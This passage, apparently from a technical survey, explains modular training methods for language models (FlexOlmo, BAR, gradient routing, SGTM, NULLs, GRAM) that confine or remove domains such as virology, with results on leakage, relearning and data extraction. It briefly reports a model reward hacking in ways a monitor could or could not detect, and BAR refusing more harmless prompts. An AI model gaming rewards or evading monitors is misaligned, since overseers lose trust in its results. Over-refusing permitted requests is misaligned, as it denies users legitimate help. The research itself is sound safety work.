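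Routing errors also matter more in practice than in the tests, where the router usually receives a whole question. Given only the first 32 tokens of a document, the router chose the same cluster as it did for the full document 87.8 per cent of the time, and with eight tokens this fell to 48 per cent. For ordinary domains, a short question sent to the wrong copy may get a slightly worse answer. But if one copy was trained on dangerous virology, the developer can't rely on the router and has to restrict that copy to authorised users.

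### Keeping a restricted domain out of the seed

Apple's clusters group text by similarity, which is a poor guide to danger. A biology cluster could contain school textbooks alongside papers on making viruses more infectious, with the relevant chemistry in another cluster. The seed model is also trained on every cluster. In the example with 240 billion tokens, a third of the training happens before the split, so all 16 copies could start with some knowledge of virology.

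A developer can solve the second problem by deliberately choosing the restricted domain and leaving it out of the seed. Seto and colleagues suggest doing this with private data. Experiments by Li and colleagues indicate that this need not hurt performance much. With small models, a seed trained only on Wikipedia gave an average perplexity of 20.5, compared with 20.0 for a seed trained on all eight domains. Even the JavaScript seed gave 22.0, slightly better than the 22.7 of a single model trained on everything.

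The seed is then a filtered model, and any virology paper that the filter misses reaches every copy, so branching still requires filtering. But it reduces the training needed for the laboratory's version, as Rathi and Radford expected. If the general run takes 240 billion tokens and the laboratory's copy needs another 10 billion, the two versions take 250 billion training tokens in total, compared with about 480 billion for two complete runs.

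Kumaresan found that specialist models became much worse at text from outside their own domains. A laboratory that wants its copy to be as good as the public model on every other subject would probably need to mix some general text with the virology papers in the extra training, which raises the cost.

Branching also requires many models when there are several restricted domains. A user who needs two domains together needs a copy trained on both, so offering every combination of four domains would still take 16 models, though only one full-length training run. Developers can save storage by training small adapters instead of whole copies. Alternatively, they can train one expert for each domain and join the experts afterwards, as in the FlexOlmo system.

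## Joining experts that were trained apart

A hospital, a news publisher and a software company might all want a model trained on all their data, but privacy law or copyright keeps them from pooling it. They may also need to withdraw data later, for instance when a licence expires. Branching lets each owner train its own copy privately, but no single copy can answer a question that needs two owners' data.

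In federated learning, the owners train one model together by repeatedly sharing updates computed on their own data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) argue that few developers use it for language models because the constant synchronisation takes a lot of resources and performance suffers. All the updates also change the same parameters, so an owner can't easily withdraw.

A mixture-of-experts model could avoid both problems if each owner trained one expert. The developer could then join the experts and delete any of them later, so one set of experts would cover every combination of domains. But the experts have to work together without having trained together, and the router has to choose between them even though nobody can train it on all the owners' data.

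### DEMix

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), an early version of this idea, separated the experts but not the data. It replaced the MLP in every layer with eight experts, one for each domain, such as court opinions or medical papers. During training, each document's label determined which expert learned from it.

DEMix had no expert trained on every domain. Its largest model, using only the expert that matched each text, had the same average perplexity as an ordinary model (13.8). It did worse on web text, news and Reddit, probably because these overlap with other domains and gain more from shared parameters. Combining several experts for each text reduced the average perplexity to 13.4.

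Deleting an expert removed most of what the model had learned about that expert's domain. In the smallest model, average perplexity on a domain was 18.2 with its expert and 28.5 without it, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on that domain. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that deletion doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because the attention layers and token embeddings were also trained on data from every domain.

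### How FlexOlmo trains its experts

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in July 2025, adds a common expert and lets the owners keep their data. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a public model on unrestricted data. In the main test, this was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each owner takes a copy and adds a second MLP to every layer, starting with the same values as the first. The owner freezes the public model and trains only the new MLPs and their part of the router, in this case on 50 billion tokens.
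3. The owner sends the developer the new parameters and keeps the data.
4. The developer puts all the MLPs side by side in one model and combines the parts of the router. No further training is necessary.

Each new expert is trained to work with the same frozen public model, which makes the experts more likely to work with one another. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training in a smaller test, the average score was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method.

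The router gives expert i the score

sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, rᵢ is the expert's row in the router, and bᵢ is a bias. To get a starting value for the row, the owner runs 1,000 private documents through an existing model that gives similar documents similar lists of numbers, and averages the results. The row therefore starts out pointing towards the kind of text that the owner has, and the owner adjusts it while training the expert. Rows that started from random values ended up very similar to one another, which made it harder to combine the experts.

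During training, a hospital's expert competes only with the public expert, never with a law firm's, so its row may come to select it for any text unlike ordinary web pages, including contracts. The bias is negative, so the hospital's expert has to beat the public expert by a margin, which should limit it to text that suits it well. Removing the bias lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8.

### One token in one layer

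Suppose a hospital and a law firm have each added an expert, and the model is processing the word "discharge" in a patient's notes. With invented scores, the calculation in one layer might be:

| Expert | rᵢ · x | Bias | Score s | eˢ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 |
| Hospital | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.69 |
| Law firm | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

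The weights come from the softmax function, which divides each eˢ by their total, here 10.71. The layer's output is then

y = 0.25 M_public(x) + 0.69 M_hospital(x) + 0.06 M_law(x)

where each M is an expert's MLP. To save computation, the model can run only the experts with the highest scores. The next layer has its own router and may weight the experts differently. This is more flexible than Apple's split models, where one copy handles the whole text. In a sentence about discharging a debt, the attention layers would give the same word a different x, and the law firm's expert would probably score higher.

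If the hospital withdraws, the developer deletes the hospital's MLPs and router rows. The weights for this token become 0.82 for the public expert and 0.18 for the law firm's. The law firm's expert now has three times as much influence on a medical word, although it has not become any better at medicine.

### What the joined model can do

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with seven datasets standing in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The joined model had 37 billion parameters and used about 20 billion of them for each token, by running four of its eight experts. The table compares it with the public model, the specialist for each subject, and Branch-Train-Merge, which did best of the earlier methods in the smaller test.

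| Tests | Public model | Specialist | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Average over all 31 tasks, by category | 42.4 | 41.8 at best | 47.6 | 52.4 |

The researchers report an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over the public model and 10.1 per cent over earlier merging methods. The 10.1 per cent matches the averages in the table, but the rise over the public model there, from 42.4 to 52.4, is about 24 per cent, so the 41 per cent must come from a different way of averaging. About half of the rise comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do. The specialists were still better than the joined model at mathematics, code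 and poetry.

FlexOlmo also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data with the same compute, scoring 47.8 against 46.3 in the smaller test, with three private sets and 24 tasks. But the standard model needed about twice as much compute per training token, so it trained on only half the data. With twice the compute and all the data, it scored 51.5. Owners with a fixed budget may therefore lose nothing by keeping their data apart, but owners who could pool their data and pay for more training would probably get a better model.

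FlexOlmo scored 47.8 with an optional extra step, in which each owner uses a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer trains the joined router on those public documents. Without this step it scored 46.7, which is too close to 46.3 to show a real advantage with only 100 questions per subtask.

Running the joined model takes more computation than the public one because each token passes through several experts. Each new expert also adds more than 4 billion parameters to store. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces storage by replacing some full-size experts with low-rank ones similar to LoRA adapters.

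The method may not work as well outside text. *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi et al., 2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images and found that the experts still drifted apart, so their router scores weren't comparable. In one case, the joined model scored 75.0 on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, compared with 80.5 for the public model. Having each owner adjust its expert's output and router on a mixture of private and public data brought the score back to 80.5. With another model, training the router on pooled private data worked better than this adjustment on most tests, so keeping the data apart still reduced performance.

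### Opting out and extracting data

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. News is an easy domain to give up, because the public model scored 76.0 in news writing without the news collection, only 4.7 points below the full model. Removing the mathematics expert would probably hurt performance far more.

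While an expert remains in the model, its parameters may reveal some of the owner's documents. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The rates were:

- 0.1 per cent for the public model, which had never seen the documents. Some openings have such a predictable continuation that a model can complete them without having memorised the text.
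- 1.6 per cent for a separate model trained on the mathematics set.
- 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert.

Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper limit for their collections, because the mathematics set was the smallest and its expert saw the data three times. But anyone with FlexOlmo's parameters could force every token through the mathematics expert, so the 1.6 per cent figure may better indicate how much an attacker could extract. A rate of 1 per cent would be unacceptable for patient records, though harmless for web pages about algebra. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. Each data owner can decide separately whether to use it.

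The router can also reveal information about the private data, because each of its rows starts as an average of private documents. The list of public documents that an owner selects for router training can do the same. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026), whose method relies on such lists, argues that the lists contain no private information because they refer only to public data. This seems wrong, because the owner chooses the documents for their similarity to the private ones. If a hospital's list consisted mostly of papers on one rare cancer, it would reveal that many of the hospital's records were about that cancer.

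### BAR and post-training

FlexOlmo joins experts after pretraining, but a model also has to learn to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, April 2026) extends the method to the later training stages that teach these skills. Its system, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

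Freezing everything except the new expert no longer worked in post-training. A tool-use expert trained this way scored 20.3 on a tool-use test, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training. The training data marked tool calls with new tokens, but the parameters that represent tokens were frozen. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which the MLPs can hold, while post-training changes behaviour, which also requires changes in attention.

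BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared parameters at each stage:

| Stage | What the expert learns from | Shared parameters that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | A large collection of text from the domain | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | The token tables at the model's input and output |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that software can check | All, including attention |

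Mathematics and code go through all three stages, while tool use and safety need only fine-tuning. The tool-use score rose to 46.4 with the token tables unfrozen.

The original model's MLPs remain frozen as an anchor, but each owner or team ends up with a slightly different version of the shared layers. BAR averages these versions when it joins the experts. It then freezes everything except the router, which it trains on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples from every domain. Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR therefore needs some pooled data to train its router.

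Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with several other ways of adding the same four domains. In the table, BTX (Branch-Train-MiX) is an earlier method that trains whole models separately and turns them into experts. The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and tool use.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
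| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| One domain after another, without mid-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 93.1 |
| All domains together, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| All domains together, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

BAR's lead over the two methods without mid-training may come partly from that extra stage. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, joint training scored 1.4 points higher overall, almost entirely because of code. The researchers think BAR did better on safety because joint training runs reinforcement learning on mathematics and code after the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, which can weaken the refusals. However, BAR also refused more harmless requests, scoring 88.0 on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 98.8 for joint training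 without mid-training. Its chat score was also ten points below the original model's, even though BAR kept the original MLPs.

BAR's main advantage is that updates require less training. A developer who adds four domains one at a time and retrains on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data, compared with four under BAR. Replacing an old code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed the other categories by less than 2 points. But the joined model takes more compute to run than the jointly trained models, which are ordinary 7-billion-parameter networks. Using fewer experts reduces the compute but also lowers the score, from 48.2 with four of the five experts active to 38.8 with two.

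### What removing an expert guarantees

Without FlexOlmo's optional router training, an owner's documents can change only that owner's MLPs and router rows, because the public model is frozen and the other owners train without those documents. Deleting those parameters therefore leaves the same model that the others would have produced if the owner had never taken part. A relearning test on that model would measure only what the public model and the remaining experts had learned.

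The guarantee covers only one owner's copy of the data. If a publisher's articles also appear in the public web text or in another owner's collection, the model will still have learned from them. Shi and colleagues designed their sets not to overlap, but real owners who can't see one another's data would find it hard to check for overlap.

Removing the data's influence may also not remove the capability. Singha and colleagues deleted the expert trained on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, and the score on the TextVQA test rose from 42.7 to 45.2. Deleting the expert trained on a different set of image questions lowered the TextVQA score to 34.8. Keeping the capability would be fine for a publisher whose licence had expired, but not for a developer trying to remove knowledge of virology. The developer would also have to filter virology out of the public data and every other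 expert's data.

Joint router training weakens the guarantee, because the remaining router rows have adjusted to the removed expert. A developer can fix this by saving the original rows and repeating the router training without the departed owner. MetaMoE's final stage also trains the experts together, so the developer would also need to save the original experts.

Deleting an expert from BAR leaves more of its domain's influence in the model. For example, deleting the mathematics expert doesn't remove what reinforcement learning on mathematics contributed to the averaged attention layers, or the effect of mathematics examples on the router. A developer who had kept the separate versions could average the others again and retrain the router, which would take much less compute than retraining the whole model. GRAM trains its modules together in a single run, so a developer would have no separate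 versions to return to.

If the developer has already published the joined model, anyone who downloaded it can keep using the deleted expert.

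## Confining chosen data to a removable part of one network

FlexOlmo and BAR keep domains apart by training each expert in its own run. A developer who holds all the data can instead train one network in a single run and control which parameters each document changes. If training on virology papers changes only a known group of neurons, deleting that group should leave a model with little knowledge of virology.

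### Gradient routing

This approach comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In its simplest form, the developer multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

θ_new = θ_old − η m(x) ∇L(θ_old)

Here m(x) holds one number for each parameter, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A 1 lets example x change the parameter as usual, and a 0 prevents the change. The mask affects only what the model learns from x, so the model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.

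Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they let most of the layers learn only through a single entry in the list of numbers that represents each position in the text. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". Increasing the entry's value made the model write about California.

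Gradient routing removes a capability by adding new neurons to the network, routing the forget data to them during training, and then deleting them. A few more training steps on retain data repair the damage from the deletion. One test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only some of these forest stories were labelled, routing raised the model's loss on them more than filtering did with the same labels. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for the method, reports a rise of about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half of the forest stories were labelled. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

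### Absorption

Routing can beat a filter that uses the same labels, even though unlabelled forest stories train the whole network in both cases. Cloud and colleagues explain the difference by absorption. The labelled stories first build features in the new neurons that are useful for forest stories in general, so these features also help to predict the unlabelled ones. Because the model already predicts the unlabelled stories fairly well, the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

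A model with two parameters shows how training the removable part on labelled examples reduces what the rest of the network learns from unlabelled ones. Suppose the model predicts r + f, where f is the removable parameter and r is the rest of the network. If the correct value is 1 and the loss is ½(r + f − 1)², the gradient for r is r + f − 1. When both parameters are zero, an unlabelled example gives r a gradient of −1. If labelled examples have already raised f to 0.8 while r is still zero, the gradient is −0.2, so the same unlabelled example changes r a fifth as much.

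This works only if the removable neurons are active when the model processes the unlabelled text. In DEMix, an unlabelled forest story goes to the general expert while the forest expert is off. Cloud and colleagues tried a version of DEMix on the stories, and when any forest stories lacked labels, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. The forum post points out that the removable part also has to be large enough to hold the domain.

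The evidence from a larger model is positive but modest. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). After the researchers repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two biology papers, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on biology, compared with 0.03 on general text. The biology figure hardly changed when they left out the 20 routed words, so the removal affected more than those words.

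### How SGTM trains a model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), a stricter version of gradient routing. SGTM reserves a few neurons and one attention head in every layer as forget parameters and treats the rest of the network as retain parameters. It also sorts the training data into three groups: forget data, which the developer is confident belong to the restricted domain; retain data, which the developer is confident don't; and unlabelled data, which are everything else.

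To see what happens to each kind of example in one training step, take the two-parameter model with r = 0.2, f = 0.4, a step size of 0.1 and, as before, a correct value of 1.

| Example | Prediction | Gradient for r | Gradient for f | r afterwards | f afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget, such as a biology article | 0.6 | −0.4, replaced by 0 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Retain, such as an article on opera | 0.2, with f switched off | −0.8 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
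| Unlabelled, such as an article on farming | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

For the biology article, SGTM uses the whole network to make the prediction but updates only f. For the opera article, it sets f to zero before making the prediction, so the prediction depends on r alone and f learns nothing. This trains the network as it will run once f is deleted. For the farming article, SGTM takes an ordinary training step that updates both parameters, and it relies on absorption to keep most of any biology in the article out of r.

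After training, the developer sets every forget parameter to zero. In their experiments, Shilov and colleagues adjusted the model's output slightly before measuring the loss, because deleting parameters can make some words far too improbable, which exaggerates how much knowledge was removed.

### Why SGTM masks parameter gradients

Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to activations, the numbers that neurons pass on to the next part of the network. Training calculates gradients backwards from the output, so blocking one at an activation also affects everything before it. In an MLP with neuron activations a = σ(W₁h) and output y = W₂a, the calculation includes

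∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) aᵀ

∂L/∂a = W₂ᵀ (∂L/∂y)

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row. Suppose a biology article arrives and the developer sets ∂L/∂a to zero for the retain neurons. Their rows in W₁ stop changing, as intended. But ∂L/∂W₂ doesn't depend on ∂L/∂a, so the retain neurons' columns in W₂ still learn from the article. Earlier layers receive their gradients partly through ∂L/∂a, so they now get an incomplete signal, and the parameters that should be learning biology learn it less well.

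SGTM avoids both problems by calculating the full gradient first and then setting the entries for retain parameters to zero. The difference was large when Shilov and colleagues compared the methods on Wikipedia. The older method finished training with about the same losses on both biology and general text as a filtered model had a fifth of the way through its training. They also tried a version of SGTM that let W₂ learn from all the data. It ended with better general performance than full SGTM, but had a worse trade-off between general performance and forgetting than filtering.

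### Spanish stories with missing labels

To test SGTM with missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, and treated a varying share of the Spanish stories as unlabelled.

When only 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the filtered model learned noticeably more Spanish than one trained on perfectly filtered data. SGTM's loss on Spanish stayed almost as high as with the perfect filter. But the filtered model was better at English. SGTM finished training with about the same level of English as the filtered model reached 80 per cent of the way through.

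The researchers measured how much Spanish got into the retain parameters by comparing SGTM with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067

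A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish data unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. If this trend continued, SGTM would tolerate missing labels better as models grew, but the largest model tested is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

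Across a wider range of label quality, SGTM's advantage over filtering in forgetting Spanish was greatest when the labels identified between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish text. When they identified all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well.

Spanish is an easy domain to separate, since many of its words never appear in English stories. The missing labels were also random, so the labelled stories were typical of the unlabelled ones. A real virology classifier would more likely miss particular kinds of document, such as farming articles with two sentences on infection, and training on the labelled papers might build no features that help predict the missed documents. Roland and colleagues list this kind of labelling error as an open question for GRAM, their multi-module method.

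It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from absorption. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with perfect labels, then measured the gradients from new examples without applying any masks. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the forget parameters than English stories, relative to the size of the parameters. But in the retain parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

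Ward and colleagues, whose method for reducing reward hacking is also a form of gradient routing, did not find such a strong separation in small exploratory experiments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They define absorption more narrowly, as a larger share of each update going to the removable neurons, and treat the effect in the two-parameter example, where a good prediction makes every update smaller, as a separate mechanism. A simpler explanation applied in their arithmetic experiment, where the model was already earning high rewards from the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, so it never took up the undetectable kinds.

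### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article to a topic, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Shilov and colleagues did not hide any labels this time, but many articles under other topics contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

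They converted loss into compute, much as with the compute ratio, but reported the shortfall as a penalty. A penalty of 95 per cent means the model is only as good as an unfiltered one trained with 5 per cent of the compute. A negative penalty means it is better than the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
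| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6 per cent. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered ones used more of those steps for general articles.

SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. This is useful if related articles contain biology that a developer must remove. Shilov and colleagues also found that, at any given level of general performance, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter, and they found the same when they repeated the experiment with military history. But part of that comparison uses filtered models from earlier in training. At the end of training, the weak filter did better than SGTM on everything the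 developer wanted to keep, and it had already removed most of the biology.

The choice therefore depends on whether the remaining biology knowledge matters. An unfiltered model would need about 5 per cent of the compute to match the knowledge left by the weak filter, and only 1 per cent to match what SGTM leaves. A small model's loss can't show whether this knowledge matters because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, a frontier model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. One reader of the forum post argues instead that, as labels approach completeness, general performance becomes the deciding factor and filtering is probably better. Judging by the Wikipedia results, the reader seems right about domains that a classifier can identify well.

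### Relearning the biology

Deleting the forget parameters would achieve little if the model could quickly recover the biology. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the unfiltered model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
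| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The model treated with RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, recovered its biology knowledge about seven times as fast as the SGTM model. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained, which suggests it was largely learning the subject again.

SGTM's slightly worse general performance might have slowed its relearning. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at the start, so some of the knowledge was probably only suppressed. SGTM is thus about as hard to reverse as filtering, but probably no harder.

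### Two versions from one run

A single SGTM run can in principle produce both a complete model for a laboratory and a public version with the forget parameters set to zero. But in the main Wikipedia test, the complete model was bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. Biology articles could change only 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one attention head in each layer, which was too little to learn the subject well.

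Shilov and colleagues got a more useful pair of models by reserving 256 neurons and letting biology articles also change W₂ and the table that turns tokens into numbers. Before the deletion, the penalty on biology fell to 30 per cent. After it, the penalty was 88 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the weak filter. The laboratory's model was therefore much better, but the public one kept more biology. A developer who needs both versions has to accept some leakage to get a capable laboratory model.

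### NULLs and six million sources

SGTM separates one broad domain. A developer who expects requests to remove individual articles or books would need a removable part for each one, and reserving separate neurons for millions of sources would make the network enormous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead introduces models called NULLs, in which sources share neurons.

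Each layer of the Wikipedia model has a shared backbone of 500 neurons, which every article uses, and a pool of 8,000 neurons called sinks. Each article uses 100 sinks. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with the article's title picks them, so the same title always gives the same 100 and the developer doesn't need to store the list. The other 7,900 sinks are off while the model trains on that article, so they learn nothing from it.

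Two articles have an average of

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common. With about 6 million articles, each sink serves roughly 75,000 of them, so no neuron belongs to one article. What identifies an article is its combination of sinks.

With NULLs, every article still changes the backbone. Ghosal and colleagues rely on a difference in interference, which they first described in *Memorization Sinks* (2025). Updates from other articles soon overwrite a fact in the backbone if it appears in only one article. That article's sinks change much less often and can learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, the backbone gets little further gradient from it, as in absorption. The backbone retains facts that appear in many articles because those articles keep reinforcing them. *Memorization Sinks* also used sinks, but provided no way to tell which source had contributed to which sink.

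NULLs can't guarantee that a source has had no influence on the shared parameters. A publisher whose contract requires such a guarantee would need something closer to FlexOlmo.

### Forgetting one article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. For each question, they divided the probability the model assigned to the correct answer by the average probability it assigned to several plausible wrong ones, adjusting for length. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 3. They counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1.

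To make the model forget an article, the researchers switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar remaining article. The ratio hardly changed for facts found in several articles, but it fell towards zero for most facts found only in the target article. Some of those facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could usually answer questions about them too, presumably by working them out from related articles. The results closely matched retraining. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged the model's knowledge of facts in related articles about as quickly as they removed the target facts.

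The sinks didn't make the model worse in general. It averaged 56.0 per cent on four standard tests, against 55.5 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size, a difference well within the margin of error. In smaller experiments, using more sinks for each article let the model memorise more without making the article harder to remove. Increasing the overlap between articles caused slightly more of their content to leak into the backbone.

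### Removing the Harry Potter books

A source can also be a collection of documents. Ghosal and colleagues grouped ordinary web text into 5,000 clusters of similar pages and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. Given the opening words of the first book, the trained model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with the books' sinks on, and about a city council meeting with them off.

With those sinks off, the model's loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model trained only on the web text. Computer-optimised prompts for extracting passages worked no better on it than on the web-only model. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on part of the books, they learned at about the same rate, whereas the same training undid the effect of a post-hoc method within ten steps.

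These attacks assume that the attacker can't turn the sinks back on. If a developer published the parameters and merely stopped using the Harry Potter sinks, anyone who knew the source's name and the number generator could find them again. Setting the sinks to zero would prevent this but also remove neurons that other sources use. One deletion would take 1.25 sinks from the average Wikipedia article. After 100 deletions, about 72 per cent of the pool would be gone, since each sink has a 28 per cent chance (0.9875¹⁰⁰) of avoiding all 100 lists. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for only a few requests, unless the pool is much larger.

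### Choosing the source for a prompt

SGTM doesn't require identifying a prompt's topic, because the same parameters are active for every prompt. NULLs require selecting a set of sinks for each prompt. The researchers gave the model the correct source when they tested what it remembered, but a company answering a customer's question usually wouldn't know the source.

For real use, Ghosal and colleagues propose turning the prompt into a list of numbers and choosing the source whose text has the most similar list. Answering which of two minor poets was born first may require facts from two articles, but the model will use the sinks for only one of them. The researchers leave such questions to future work.

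The developer also has to define the sources before training. If each source is a publisher, the developer can't remove one author's work separately, but if each is an article, a request to remove everything about one person may involve thousands of sources. Fine-tuning the finished model to follow instructions might also move facts from the sinks into the backbone, and Ghosal and colleagues don't yet know how to prevent this.

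## One model with several removable modules

SGTM separates one broad domain from the rest of a model, and NULLs separate millions of small sources. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are designed for developers who have a handful of broad domains to restrict, such as virology and cybersecurity, and need a removable part for each. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, developed the method with researchers at Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

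Roland and colleagues start with an ordinary transformer and add a small module for each restricted domain to the MLP in every layer. They call the original MLP the core, and it is always on. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on, and afterwards the developer chooses. The attention layers and token tables are shared, so training treats them as part of the core.

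### A virology batch and a general batch

Suppose an 800-million-parameter model is training on a batch of virology papers. It predicts each next token using the core and the virology module, with the other modules off. Training always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time, although the core contributes to every prediction.

When a batch contains ordinary text, such as cookery pages, training uses and updates only the core four times out of five. The rest of the time, it also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates both, so that the finished model can predict ordinary text well whichever modules the developer leaves on.

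GRAM is less strict than SGTM, which never lets labelled forget data update the retain parameters. GRAM also gives each module a lot of general text. Roland and colleagues sampled virology papers at three times their share of the data, but general text still made up about 97 per cent of training. The virology module therefore took part in six or seven general batches for every virology batch.

### The compute ratio

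The compute ratio compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. To calculate it, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Turning the formula round gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss ℓ:

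s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this step for the tested model's loss, divided by the step for the baseline's final loss.

With A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, a baseline trained for 10,000 steps has a loss of 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. A model with a loss of 4.27 therefore has a ratio of 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 because the fitted curve keeps falling beyond the end of the baseline's training.

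In this example, a loss only 7 per cent higher halves the ratio. A score of 0.5 on virology doesn't mean that the model knows half as much virology, because much of the early fall in loss comes from grammar and common words, which the model can learn from any text. Even a model that has never trained on a virology paper therefore scores well above zero.

### Setting the two probabilities

A developer using GRAM has to choose how often restricted text updates the core and how often general text switches on a random module. Roland and colleagues varied each setting in a small model trained on children's stories.

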